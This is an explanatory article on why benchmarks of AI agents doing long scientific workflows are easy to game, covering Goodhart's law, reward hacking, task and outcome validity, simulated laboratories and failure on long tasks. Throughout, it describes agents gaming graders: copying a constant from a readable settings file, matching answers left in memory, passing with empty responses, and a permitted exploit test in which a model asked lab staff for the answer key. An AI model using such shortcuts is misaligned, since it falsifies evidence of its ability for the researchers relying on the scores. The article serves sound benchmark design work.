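# Why benchmarks of AI agents doing long scientific workflows are easy to game and hard to interpret

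## What scientific workflow benchmarks measure and why targets distort them

A scientific workflow benchmark scores an AI agent on tasks that each cover a piece of scientific work from beginning to end. The agent reads instructions, operates instruments or software, analyses the output and hands in a result. Researchers build these benchmarks to learn how much of a laboratory's work a machine can take over. *SciWorkBench* (2026) draws its tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The Terminal-Bench team, which built an older test of agents at the command line, released Terminal-Bench-Science in August 2026 with 70 tasks from researchers' own work. An ordinary exam for a language model consists of separate questions, whereas an agent in a workflow benchmark acts many times before it is scored, and its early actions change what it finds later.

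A scientific workflow benchmark produces a single score, and people want to treat it as a measure of a much broader ability to do scientific work. Most of the trouble with these benchmarks comes from the difference between the score and that ability.

### One small task, from instructions to score

In an invented example, a coloured dye fades in solution, and a simulated spectrometer measures how much light the solution absorbs. The agent is instructed to write the fading's rate constant and its uncertainty to a results file. The simulator computes the absorbance as A(t) = A₀e^(−kt) + b plus a little random noise, where k is the rate constant and b is a constant background from the solvent and the glass. The task's author chose A₀ = 1, b = 0.1 and k = 0.020 per second, and does not show these values to the agent.

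A careful agent measures a blank (solvent without dye) to find b. It then starts the reaction, records the absorbance, discards readings spoiled by air bubbles, fits the curve, calculates the uncertainty of k and writes the results file. If an agent skips the blank and assumes b is zero, it can use the readings at 0 and 100 seconds, 1.10 and 0.235, to get k = ln(1.10/0.235)/100 = 0.0154. This value is 23% too low, but the results file still looks correct.

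The *agent* here is a language model that acts in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it stops. The *scaffold*, which some papers call the harness, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and scaffold together, so a score applies to a pair, such as Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. The *environment* is whatever the agent can read and change, here the spectrometer, the dye and the files. Its *state* is everything in it that earlier actions may have changed and later actions depend on. For example, faded dye does not recover, so an agent that did not record the reaction needs a fresh sample, which may not be available.

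The *horizon* of a task is its length, counted in dependent stages. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents, gives a usable test of dependence, which is whether one stage uses another's result. For example, the fit uses the cleaned readings and the blank, and the uncertainty estimate uses the fit. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, count single decisions and actions instead. This gives a larger number for the same task, so horizons from different papers may not be comparable. They also distinguish the horizon from context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, because a scaffold that summarises as it goes can let a model with a short context work through a long task.

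A *run* is one attempt at a task, from first action to final submission. The *run log* records the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. A *grader* turns the submission into a score. It can be a program, a person or another language model (a *model judge*), and it may use a *rubric*, a written list of conditions with credit for each. Graders have to check the outcome itself rather than rely on the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by telling the customer that it has booked a flight, and the grader should check whether the database contains a reservation.

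The simplest grader for the dye task is a program that passes any k between 0.019 and 0.021. It ignores the uncertainty, which no physicist would do, and particle physics has a real test of the same shape that takes it seriously. Novák, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HEP-Ex-Bench*, ask agents to measure quantities such as the mass of the Higgs boson in simulated data from the CMS experiment at CERN, and they score the value x and its uncertainty σ together. With t for the true value and z = (x − t)/σ, the penalty on one dataset is

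ln(σ/σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1),

where σ_ref is the uncertainty that an expert analysis reached. Suppose an agent matches the expert and states its uncertainty honestly, so that z² averages 1 and the penalty averages zero. If it claims half that uncertainty, the logarithm falls by 0.69 but the second term rises by 1.5. If it claims double, the logarithm rises by 0.69 and the second term falls by only 0.375. It loses either way.

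Over four tasks, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% of the expert analyses' score, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. A value of 50% means roughly that the analysis is as good as the expert's would be on half the data. *SciWorkBench*, which ran its models in Claude Code and Codex, reports a mean score of 57.38 for its best agent. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page, GPT-6 Astra has a *pass rate* of 68.1%, which is the share of tasks on which its submission met the full passing criterion. Because these three results are different kinds of quantities, they can't be used to rank the benchmarks or their winners.

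### Goodhart's law and its four variants

All of these scores are proxies for something that nobody can measure directly. By the mid-1970s, central bankers had seen proxies fail when used as targets. To control inflation, they had set targets for the money supply, and each country tended to pick the monetary measure that had tracked national income most steadily. Many of those relationships then broke down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He later described the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, in an account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018).

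The version most people know is blunter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 paper on audits of British universities, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the reformulation to Keith Hoskin a year earlier. Goodhart's "tend to" is the safer wording for benchmarks, because many scores stay informative for a while after laboratories start trying to raise them.

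*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. It uses G for the goal and M for the metric, and describes someone who cannot see G and so keeps whatever scores above some threshold on M.

In the *regressional* variant, M equals G plus noise. Choosing a high M means choosing partly for high noise, so G will on average fall short of what M suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. On the Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra scores 68.1% ± 3.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 63.3% ± 3.3. The gap is about as large as the combined error, so choosing the top entry means choosing partly for luck as well as skill. The effect is usually mild. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed noise only weakens the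 link between M and G, but if the discrepancy has a heavier tail than the goal, M and G correlate negatively among the top values of M. The theorem does not strictly apply to a pass rate, which cannot exceed 100%. Still, an exploit that passes every task acts rather like a heavy tail, and one would expect to find it at the top of the table.

The *extremal* variant occurs when optimisation pushes M into a region where its old relationship with G no longer holds. Agents in HEP-Ex-Bench develop their analysis on one public dataset. While the analysis is crude, a change that improves its agreement with that dataset probably improves the method too. Past some point, further agreement comes from fitting the dataset's quirks, and the analysis gives the right value for that dataset but is biased towards the same value on others. Novák and colleagues therefore freeze the finished analysis and run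 it on datasets the agent has never seen.

A *causal* failure requires someone to act directly on a link between G and M. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear example from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to refuse. When an agent has read the ticket rules, making no booking suggests it understood them. But an agent that returns only empty responses also makes no booking, and it passed 38% of the tasks without understanding anything.

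*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. Zhu and colleagues report that KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in memory that submitted code could reach. The benchmark was meant to make agents compute the answers, but their incentive was to match them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set this variant aside because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies. That was reasonable at the time, but the situation has changed. Snorkel AI describes a review process for Terminal-Bench-Science in which a deliberately cheating agent tries each task before the organisers accept it.

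The variants often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant say, but they are worth telling apart because they need different remedies. For example, more runs reduce noise but don't remove an answer left in memory.

### Pressure inside a run and pressure between models

An agent can exploit a flaw in a benchmark it has never seen. It could do this on the dye task without having been trained on it, as long as it has a general habit of looking for whatever will satisfy the check and the settings file is in an unlocked folder.

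Developers apply another kind of pressure over months by training on similar tasks, tuning the scaffold or releasing whichever version scores best. The Terminal-Bench call for contributions to the science benchmark states openly that scientists supply workflows and "frontier labs optimize against them". The purpose is good, and if training on real workflows makes agents better at them, the score and the ability rise together. The score becomes distorted when it rises faster than the ability.

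The top score on Terminal-Bench-Science has more than doubled, and the leaderboard alone cannot show why. The organisers kept 70 of 920 proposed tasks and calibrated the difficulty against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 30.0% and 22.4%. Two models from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, then reached 68.1% and 63.3% on the same tasks. Much of that jump may come from the models being more capable, and some may come from training on this style of task. Some may also come from how the tasks were selected. Reviewers rejected tasks that the leading systems solved easily, so the remaining tasks lean towards those systems' particular weaknesses, which a newer model may not share.

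The two pressures also leave different evidence. When an agent exploits a flaw during a run, the run log usually shows it, but someone has to read the log. The effects of developer pressure may not show in any run, so detecting them requires testing the agent on fresh tasks.

### When a proxy is hackable

A *shortcut* is any route to a passing score that avoids the work the task's author wanted to test. *Reward hacking* means that an agent raises its score by a shortcut that breaks the intent of the task. Intent is a slippery thing to put in a definition, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, found a way to do without it. Call a complete rule for choosing actions a policy, π. Let J₁(π) be the reward that the policy earns on average by the true measure, and J₂(π) what it earns by the proxy. The two measures are *hackable* if there are policies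 π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A switch from π′ to π then improves the proxy and makes the real thing worse.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because switching to rooms that score higher on it never leaves the owner worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth more to the owner. Rounding the values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy gives 1 for each, the attic and bedroom together score 2 and the kitchen alone scores 1, but the owner values them at 2.5 and 3.

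The dye grader that checks only k resembles the attic-only proxy. It passes an agent that guesses 0.020 but fails one that does every stage properly and gets 0.0212 because of unlucky noise.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones, where the proxy and the true reward rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. A policy's average reward is a sum over all situations and actions, with each reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that situation. Each reward function is therefore a direction in the space of those frequencies, and unless two directions coincide, some small change in the frequencies raises one average reward and lowers the other. When only a finite list of policies is allowed, non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist.

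By this standard practically every benchmark is hackable, so the label does little to distinguish one from another. The definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that any agent will find it, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definitions conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) later proposed a definition that starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward across the behaviour of some base policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy is hackable if the policy that is best by the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. This is closer to how people come to trust a benchmark, by seeing that it ranks ordinary agents sensibly, but it seems too lenient for interpreting a score. An agent could cheat on a third of the tasks, do slightly better science than its predecessor on the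 rest, and not count as hacking.

A benchmark that ranks ordinary agents sensibly is also less reassuring than it looks. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proxy and true reward rose together during training until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues propose two conditions that are more practical for someone who has to build or read a benchmark. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes a submission if and only if the agent solved the task. A benchmark can meet either condition without meeting the other. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found flaws of each kind in seven.

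Suppose the dye simulator keeps its settings, including k, in a file that the agent can open. The agent copies 0.020 into the results file and measures nothing. The grader correctly accepts the answer, because the task asked only for the right constant, so the only failure is in task validity. Task validity can also fail to the agent's disadvantage, for instance if the spectrometer software crashes on long recordings and even a skilled agent can't get the data. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes evaluation software that guards against the open-file problem by denying agents the raw data files, the hidden task specifications and the rubrics, so that they can get data only through the virtual instruments.

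Now suppose the settings file is locked, but the grader accepts anything within 30% of 0.020. The task is sound because only an agent that can measure will get the constant right, but the agent that skipped the blank and found 0.0154 also passes. If the tolerance is tight but the grader reads the number without its unit, an agent that reports 1.2 per minute, which is the same constant, fails. In both cases, the only problem is outcome validity. In a real example from Anthropic, the evaluation wrongly failed Claude Opus 4.5 on a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because the model found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether a submission passes.

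That rule is hard to satisfy in science. Even the dye task has more than one defensible analysis. One chemist subtracts the blank and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the readings, another fits the whole curve and leaves b free, and on noisy data they will report slightly different constants. The tolerance has to accept both results and still reject one from an analysis that ignores the blank. That is easy when ignoring the blank causes a 23% error, and impossible when the error is no larger than the spread between good methods. *Beyond Task Success* specifies the complete set of acceptable answers beforehand and leaves the choice of tools open, which works as long as somebody can write the set down. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a written synthesis of evidence is even comprehensive.

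In the dye example, the grader knows the correct k because someone chose it. The true constants behind real data are unknown, so a grader can compare an agent's result only with earlier measurements or an expert's analysis, either of which could be wrong. Novák and colleagues avoid this problem by injecting known values into simulated data. They use 40 such datasets for their Higgs mass task because, on a single dataset, a guess can match the true value by chance and a fluctuation can make a sound analysis miss it.

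Settled scientific results are usually in the literature, so an agent can report a Higgs mass of 125 GeV (the unit physicists use for particle masses) without opening the data. Hiding the answer file does little to prevent this. HEP-Ex-Bench varies the Higgs mass injected into its datasets, so the textbook value is wrong for a dataset built with 115 GeV.

Terminal-Bench-Science deals with the problem by narrowing its scope. Its call for contributions limited tasks to those with concrete, checkable outputs and excluded open-ended work such as generating hypotheses or reviewing literature. This protects outcome validity, but even a perfect score would cover only the part of research that begins after someone has picked the question and decided what an answer should look like.

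## How a benchmark stands in for a laboratory

Real experiments cost money, take days and use up materials, so almost every scientific workflow benchmark replaces the laboratory with something cheaper. A good substitute has to carry out a wide range of experiments and give readings close to a real instrument's. Most substitutes do one of these much better than the other.

Suppose the agent in the dye task tries to warm the solution to 40 °C to see whether the dye fades faster. This is a sensible experiment that the task's author did not plan for. The response the agent gets depends on the kind of environment.

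### Fixed data and rule-based simulators

The simplest substitute for a laboratory is a folder of finished measurements. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) puts most benchmarks for science agents, including Terminal-Bench-Science, in this class. If nobody measured the dye at 40 °C, the agent cannot find out how it behaves at that temperature. Such a benchmark therefore tests how well the agent analyzes data, but not how well it chooses experiments. If the answer has already been published, as the Higgs mass has, the agent can also report it without doing the analysis.

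A rule-based simulator is a program that calculates the result of each action. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is an early one that simulates a text-only house with ten connected locations. It has 25 kinds of action and 30 tasks from elementary-school science. In one task, the agent has to determine whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It finds the fork, wires it into a circuit with a battery and a bulb, and checks whether the bulb lights up.

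Heat, electricity and plant growth follow general rules in ScienceWorld, so an agent can take routes that nobody scripted, such as melting ice over a campfire instead of on the stove. But it can only investigate what the rules cover. The simulated circuits have no resistance, so an agent could not measure *how well* the fork conducts. The dye simulator has the same limit, since its formula does not include temperature. Warming the solution would either produce an error or leave the curve unchanged. An unchanged curve would be worse than an error, because the agent would reasonably conclude that temperature does not matter.

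Wang and colleagues also paired some tasks to test for recalled answers. One version names the fork, and the other has an "unknown substance B" that the agent can only identify by experiment. The agents of 2022 were too weak for the comparison to show anything. The best one averaged 0.17 out of 1, and agents had trouble even finding their way around the house. *State2State* (2026) uses ScienceWorld to train agents, so a high ScienceWorld score today may partly reflect practice on the same rules.

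*DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on a whole cycle of discovery, from hypothesis to action. Its simulator has 14 actions and 120 tasks, and a random seed changes the solution from one version of a task to the next. In the reactor task, the agent must discover how a crystal's resonance frequency depends on a measured property such as its density, then use that relationship to tune a reactor. Agents are scored on whether they finished the task, which relevant steps they took, and whether they stated the law behind the answer.

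Explanation needs its own marks because people can complete a task without understanding it. Eleven scientists with master's degrees or doctorates tried 16 of the tasks. They completed 66% on average but earned only 55% of the marks for explanation, because some of them, when stuck, tried every possible frequency. This kind of brute force is tempting in a simulator because the rules are finite and another try takes almost no effort. The agent with the highest completion rate, which ran on GPT-4o, finished 38% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hardest.

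### Replaying recorded measurements

Wen and Liu's benchmark limits how many experiments an agent can run and bases their results on real measurements. It consists of six campaigns, each built on a published study with hundreds or thousands of measurements. The agent orders experiments in batches, and a laboratory service looks up what the original researchers measured, except in one campaign, which uses a model fitted to the study's data. In the nuclease campaign, the agent searches 20,000 variants of a DNA-cutting enzyme for more active ones. It may measure 384 of them (1.9%), in four rounds of 96. No campaign lets an agent measure more than 11% of the options, so the agent has to learn from each round before it orders the next.

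A replay cannot carry out an experiment that isn't among its recorded designs. The service rejects any such order without charge. For example, the agent could warm the dye to 40 °C only if someone had already done so and recorded the result.

The service records every accepted order in a ledger that the agent cannot change. At the end, the agent submits a small program that must predict which unseen designs will do well. The grader uses both the ledger and the program. To pass, the agent must have found enough good designs, and its program's predictions must be accurate enough. Wen and Liu also test the benchmark itself with *control runs*, which use agents built to fail or to succeed. An agent that does nothing must score 0, and a reference solution must score 1.

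Replays have a weakness: the original researchers chose what to measure, and their choices can leave patterns in the data that an agent can exploit. In one campaign, the goal is a protein that detects lead in water without reacting to zinc. The original researchers had used a model to pick the later variants, and Wen and Liu found that counting a variant's mutations was enough to rank these variants well (0.729, where a perfect ranking scores 1) without any new measurements. They therefore took the test set from the study's initial library. In the nuclease data, the share of active variants ranged from 0.5% to 76% between sub-libraries, so they withheld the design round and the sub-library name to keep an agent from using them to find active enzymes without learning anything about enzymes.

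Some leakage remains. In the lead campaign, a tally based only on which protein positions the study altered still passes both tests on 2 of 30 random divisions of the data. GPT-6 Astra in Codex has the best overall result, 72% of 18 trials, which is one trial more than Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, at 67%.

### A language model in the laboratory's role

A language model accepts any request an agent can put into words. If the agent requests data for the dye at 40 °C, the model will return a curve, probably one that shows the dye fading faster, consistent with textbook chemistry. But the numbers don't come from any particular measurement or calculation.

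Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested GPT-4 as a simulator and judged it unreliable. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested seven later models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each model the full current state of a small software environment and the code of the tool that the agent was calling, and asked it to predict the tool's reply and the new state. The models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Extra reasoning raised DeepSeek's accuracy on state-changing calls from 10% to 19% but did not change GPT-5.4's.

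The test is a little harsh because it requires an exact match, and about a quarter of the failures on larger changes involved a value, such as a timestamp, that nobody could predict from the code. A more worrying problem for a benchmark is that an agent would often have seen no sign of an error. For four of the seven models, at least half of the wrong states on larger changes came with exactly the right reply.

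The models also created false obstacles. In one case, the agent submitted three valid wildlife sightings, and three models rejected them, wrongly treating latitudes such as 38.75 as impossible. An agent in a simulated laboratory might abandon a good experiment after a similar error. But Liu and colleagues tested software such as record-keeping systems, so the percentages may not carry over to chemistry or biology.

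*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains models specifically to act as environments and cites earlier evidence that such training makes them more accurate. But *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) points out that text which closely resembles the real environment's output may still lead an agent to a different decision than the real output would.

An agent that can talk to the laboratory can also game the benchmark by asking for the answer or by repeating an experiment until it gets a favorable result. Repetition can work if the laboratory responds inconsistently to the same request. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) had the model DeepSeek-flash play a laboratory with only the task description to go on, and the model answered 31% of repeated requests inconsistently.

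### A twin built from one laboratory's records

Wan and Zhu's benchmark, published in November 2026, has 52 tasks from the physical sciences, the life sciences and engineering. In each task, the tested agent sends requests to a second agent, the TwinLab agent, which stands in for a particular laboratory and works from that laboratory's files. A language model interprets the requests but isn't allowed to make up the numbers.

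A task starts from a real research record, such as an open notebook or a paper with its raw data. Wan and Zhu choose a cutoff in the record. The agent receives a *handoff*, which contains the data, protocols and interim conclusions from before the cutoff. It never sees the *hidden truth*, which is what the record shows after the cutoff. One task puts the agent in charge of bone preparation at a radiocarbon laboratory in 2002, after filtered bone samples in a blind test had come out too old. The agent must explain the error, correct the procedure and decide what to do about 208 earlier dates.

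The agent designs its own experiments and describes them in ordinary language, specifying the materials, settings, order and number of repeats. Each laboratory lists its procedures and available settings, but the agent may also ask for other values. Listing only the settings that the real laboratory used would reveal where its scientists had looked, so 100 of the 471 values listed across all tasks are ones that the real laboratory never ran.

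The TwinLab agent searches the record for the requested conditions and returns the recorded value if there is one. Otherwise it runs a *calculator*, a deterministic program that Wan and Zhu wrote for that task, for instance by fitting a physical model to the laboratory's measurements. It then writes the numbers in the instrument's format. Independent samples get random noise that matches the size of the variation between repeats in the real laboratory.

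A twin with recorded dye runs at 30 and 50 °C could answer a request for 40 °C by interpolation, provided its builders had written down a basis for doing so. If neither the record nor the literature covers the quantity, the TwinLab agent replies that it cannot simulate it and charges nothing. This is more honest than inventing a curve, but the agent being tested still gets no result.

Nearly everything else uses up part of a budget, which is counted in units such as laboratory days or wells on a test plate. In 49 of the tasks, the budget is between one and three times what an expert's solution needs, with a median of 1.6, so an agent can test a few wrong ideas but not all of them.

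Some samples can also be used only once. In one task, the agent must choose lithium cells for 13 battery packs on seabed instruments, and the only discharge test destroys the cell. Claude Opus 5.5 planned to test only spare cells, but then discharged some it needed for the packs. If it could have reset the simulator, it could have undone the mistake.

After each request, ordinary code saves a session record of what the agent has spent and used up. The language model does not have to track this itself, which avoids the silent errors in state that Liu and colleagues found. After the run, a script repeats every calculator command and checks the numbers, the charges and the state.

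A third agent, a model judge, grades the final report. Wan and Zhu divide the information among the three like this:

| Material | Tested agent | TwinLab agent | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff from before the cutoff | yes | yes | yes |
| Full record and raw files | no | yes | yes |
| Hidden truth | no | yes | yes |
| Conditions for full credit | no | yes | yes |
| Maximum score of each rubric item | no | no | yes |
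| Tested agent's commands and searches | yes | no | yes |
| How the twin produced each reading | no | yes | yes |

The agent that answers questions is given the hidden truth because its readings have to agree with the real cause of the problem, even if the laboratory discovered that cause only years later. To avoid revealing the cause, it is instructed to report only what an experiment would show. If the tested agent asks whether X is the cause, the answering agent replies that this would need an experimental test.

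The rubric gives credit for correct conclusions and, separately, for reaching them through evidence from the run. Each task has a few core items, and a report that misses full credit on any of them scores 0 for the whole task. An average score on TwinLab-Bench is therefore closer to a pass rate than to a measure of general quality.

### What the checks found

Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, with 45.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (40.2), GPT-6.1-sol (31.7) and GPT-6 Astra (30.7), all at high reasoning effort. A low score can mean that the tasks are hard or that the benchmark is broken, so Wan and Zhu replayed an expert's recorded solution to every task. These solutions averaged 97.8, which shows that a competent scientist can succeed in the twin.

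They then tested whether the twin returns the right readings. They took 63 requests from the expert solutions to 12 tasks, all for conditions that the real laboratory had recorded, and made each request in two sessions. DeepSeek-flash simulated the laboratory in every session. When it had only the task description, 41% of its replies deviated from the record. This fell to 14% with the raw materials added and to 2% (3 of 126 replies) with the full TwinLab system.

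The correct value was already in the files, so the 2% mainly shows that the system looks things up reliably and is little evidence of how it handles new experiments. Even with the 41% version, the expert's report passed in 17 of 24 sessions, compared with 23 with the twin, so a benchmark can return many wrong readings before the problem is clear from its scores.

To better test the calculators on new conditions, Wan and Zhu hid some recorded measurements from three tasks and had a separate session rebuild the calculators without them. The median error was 0.74% for conditions between recorded ones and 2.47% for conditions beyond them. In a second round, they hid one of four proteins that coat the slides in an experiment on molecular motors, and the rebuilt calculator predicted its average effect to within 0.6%. Over both rounds, 19 of 29 hidden readings fell within twice the normal variation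 between repeats, which is good, but about a third fell outside.

Because the records are public, an agent might also be able to answer from memory. In a closed-book session without tools, Opus 5.5 named the source of 9 tasks but recalled the conclusion of none, and it worked out the answer for 2 without any data. Fable 5.2 named 16 sources and recalled one conclusion. Fable 5.2 did no better on the tasks it recognised, scoring 49.0 on those and 58.7 on the 15 whose source it could not name.

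The altered-truth test is more convincing because it is based on what an agent does during a run. Wan and Zhu left the handoff unchanged but replaced the real cause of the problem with another documented one, so an agent that relied on memory would report the old cause. They made 11 such changes. In one case, the agent never ran an experiment that touched the changed part. In 8 of the other 10, its conclusion followed the new cause. In another, it got only the direction right, and in the last, its conclusion fitted the new cause but the agent had not verified it.

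They also gave Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-flash 33 tasks with an experiment budget of zero, and neither agent passed any. With the normal budget, DeepSeek-flash passed 6 of the same tasks, and 28 were passed by at least one of the tested agents. The result is weaker than it sounds because the rubric requires evidence from the run, which an agent without experiments cannot supply. Such an agent could fail even if its report contained the right answer. The test also leaves out 19 tasks, including most or all of the 11 that offer no experiments even with the normal budget.

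On four tasks, Wan and Zhu told Opus 5.5 that the laboratory was simulated and that the model was free to exploit any weakness. All nine of its attempts failed. In seven, it asked the laboratory staff for things they should not reveal, such as the conclusion or the answer key. The failures are reassuring about direct requests to the staff, but nine attempts by one model are a small sample.

In separate runs, Opus 5.5 was asked to look for flaws in the simulation. It claimed to find 39, of which 13 were real, and none of the 13 affected the scoring. On one task built from public data, every reading it called physically implausible was a real measurement.

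Budget limits explain only some of the failures. Of the 21 runs that Opus 5.5 failed on tasks where experiments use up a budget, only 8 had used at least 90% of it. When the budget was doubled, 2 of these 8 passed, including the radiocarbon task, where the score rose from 0 to 95. More often, the agent settled on an explanation without running the experiment that could have ruled it out. When a test for sugar in oysters read about 30% low, Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water, concluded they were not at fault, and never tested the one-microlitre transfer that was losing the sample.

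### Extrapolation, leaks and labour

The twin's results are well supported only near the conditions in its record. Of the 189 decisive experiments in the expert solutions, 78% use recorded conditions, 15% partly extend them and 7% fall outside them. To see how much the builders' extrapolations matter, Wan and Zhu replaced them in six tasks with equally plausible ones and had three models retry the tasks. Between 12% and 44% of the calculators' outputs changed, but only 2 of 12 comparable runs switched between passing and failing.

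In the radiocarbon task, one agent changed its recommendation after measuring very small samples, where the reading depended entirely on an extrapolated residue. Wan and Zhu acknowledge that the correct conclusion also depends on the size of that residue. The builder's choice therefore helps determine which conclusion counts as correct, and even a better scientist would have no way of knowing this.

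Agents can still depart from the expert's path. In successful runs, 36% of requests had no counterpart in the expert solution, and most of these were controls the agents designed themselves. But the twin cannot reward an original experiment far from anything the laboratory tried.

A language model serving as the environment can also make mistakes. Wan and Zhu threw out and repeated 5% of runs, for reasons such as a leaked answer, a contradiction or the refusal of a reasonable experiment. They also audited 7,808 replies from the remaining runs and found that the judge had missed one partial leak of the hidden truth, in a run that still scored 0.

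DeepSeek-flash simulates the laboratory, grades the reports and is one of the agents being tested, which is an awkward combination. Wan and Zhu repeated 10 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulating the laboratory and Opus 5.5 grading the reports, and every score stayed within the range of the earlier runs. But the tested agent was again DeepSeek-flash, so they did not check whether the other agents' scores would be as stable.

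The labour of building such a benchmark is probably the hardest problem to engineer away. Wan and Zhu reviewed about 375 possible sources to get 52 tasks. Each source had to have a definite answer, raw data to support new readings and a finding that required a specific diagnosis, which excludes much ordinary research. Each task then needed its own calculators, a literature search to justify the extrapolations, a rubric and a replay of the expert solution. Opus 5.5, the model that placed second on the benchmark, helped them create it through Claude Code.

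Running the laboratory and the judge is cheap by comparison, at about $55 for all 52 tasks. But the tasks are now public, and future models may be trained on them. Replacing a task requires finding another laboratory that ran into a problem, worked out the cause and kept good notes.

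## Why longer tasks fail more often, and how to tell the causes apart

Agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 259 tasks, giving them 1,780 tools from physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences. GPT-5 solved 60.6% of the tasks with up to three steps, 38.6% of those with four to seven, and 30.9% of those with eight or more. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and stronger models have replaced it, so these success rates are out of date. But all 19 models did worse on the longest group of tasks than on the shortest.

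Shen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's fall mainly to failures in carrying out multi-step workflows. But its success rate could fall this much even if it had the same chance p of getting any step right, early or late. Tasks in the shortest tier have at most three steps, so a success rate of 60.6% means that p is at most 0.606^(1/3), or 0.846. GPT-5 would then complete an eight-step task at most 0.846⁸ = 26% of the time, and longer tasks less often. It actually succeeded on 30.9% of tasks this long, so its fall was if anything slightly smaller than a constant p would produce.

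The tiers also only roughly indicate how much the agent did. GPT-5 averaged only 3.41 tool calls per task, although 79% of the tasks have four or more steps, and it solved 32.3% of the tasks without any tools. Shen and colleagues also discarded every candidate task on which four leading models averaged above 50%. The short tasks that remained are probably unusually hard for their length, which would make the curve look flatter than it should.

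### Three causes behind one curve

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, distinguish three causes that a falling curve mixes together.

*Error compounding* makes longer tasks fail more often even if the agent's ability and the difficulty of the work stay the same. If an agent completes each of four stages 80% of the time, it completes all four 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time.

Longer tasks may also contain *harder stages*. In the dye task, estimating the uncertainty of k is harder than measuring the blank. A short version that stopped after the blank would look easier partly because it left out the uncertainty estimate.

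Finally, the agent's own earlier work can make later work harder, which Peng and colleagues call *trajectory-induced degradation*. The agent may have left a spoiled reading in the data file, or lost sight of its instructions in a long transcript. *Context rot* is the narrower case in which the growing text in front of the model does the harm. (Outdated information and drift from the goal belong here too, and the next section covers them.)

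The distinction matters for improving the agent, because better memory will not help one whose only problem is an 80% success rate at every stage. It also matters for benchmark design, because the steps of a long task may not depend on each other. If an agent measures a hundred unrelated dye samples, a mistake on one leaves the other 99 intact. A single five-stage analysis is shorter, but an early mistake can affect every later stage because each depends on the one before.

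### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose predicting how often the agent should complete the whole task from how well it does each stage alone, then comparing the prediction with the actual completion rate. The benchmark's builders divide the task into stages, each with a condition for completion. For each stage, they prepare a *checkpoint*, a saved starting point at which all earlier work is correct. The checkpoint fixes the state of the environment, the history the agent can see, what it has been told and its budget. The same model and scaffold must do both the separate stages and the full task.

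Let q_i be the probability that the agent completes stage i from its checkpoint. For the dye task, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Stage | What the checkpoint supplies | q_i |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the blank | Solvent and a working spectrometer | 0.95 |
| Record the reaction | A correct blank | 0.90 |
| Discard spoiled readings | A correct blank and a full recording | 0.85 |
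| Fit the rate constant | Clean readings | 0.90 |
| Estimate the uncertainty | A correct fit | 0.80 |

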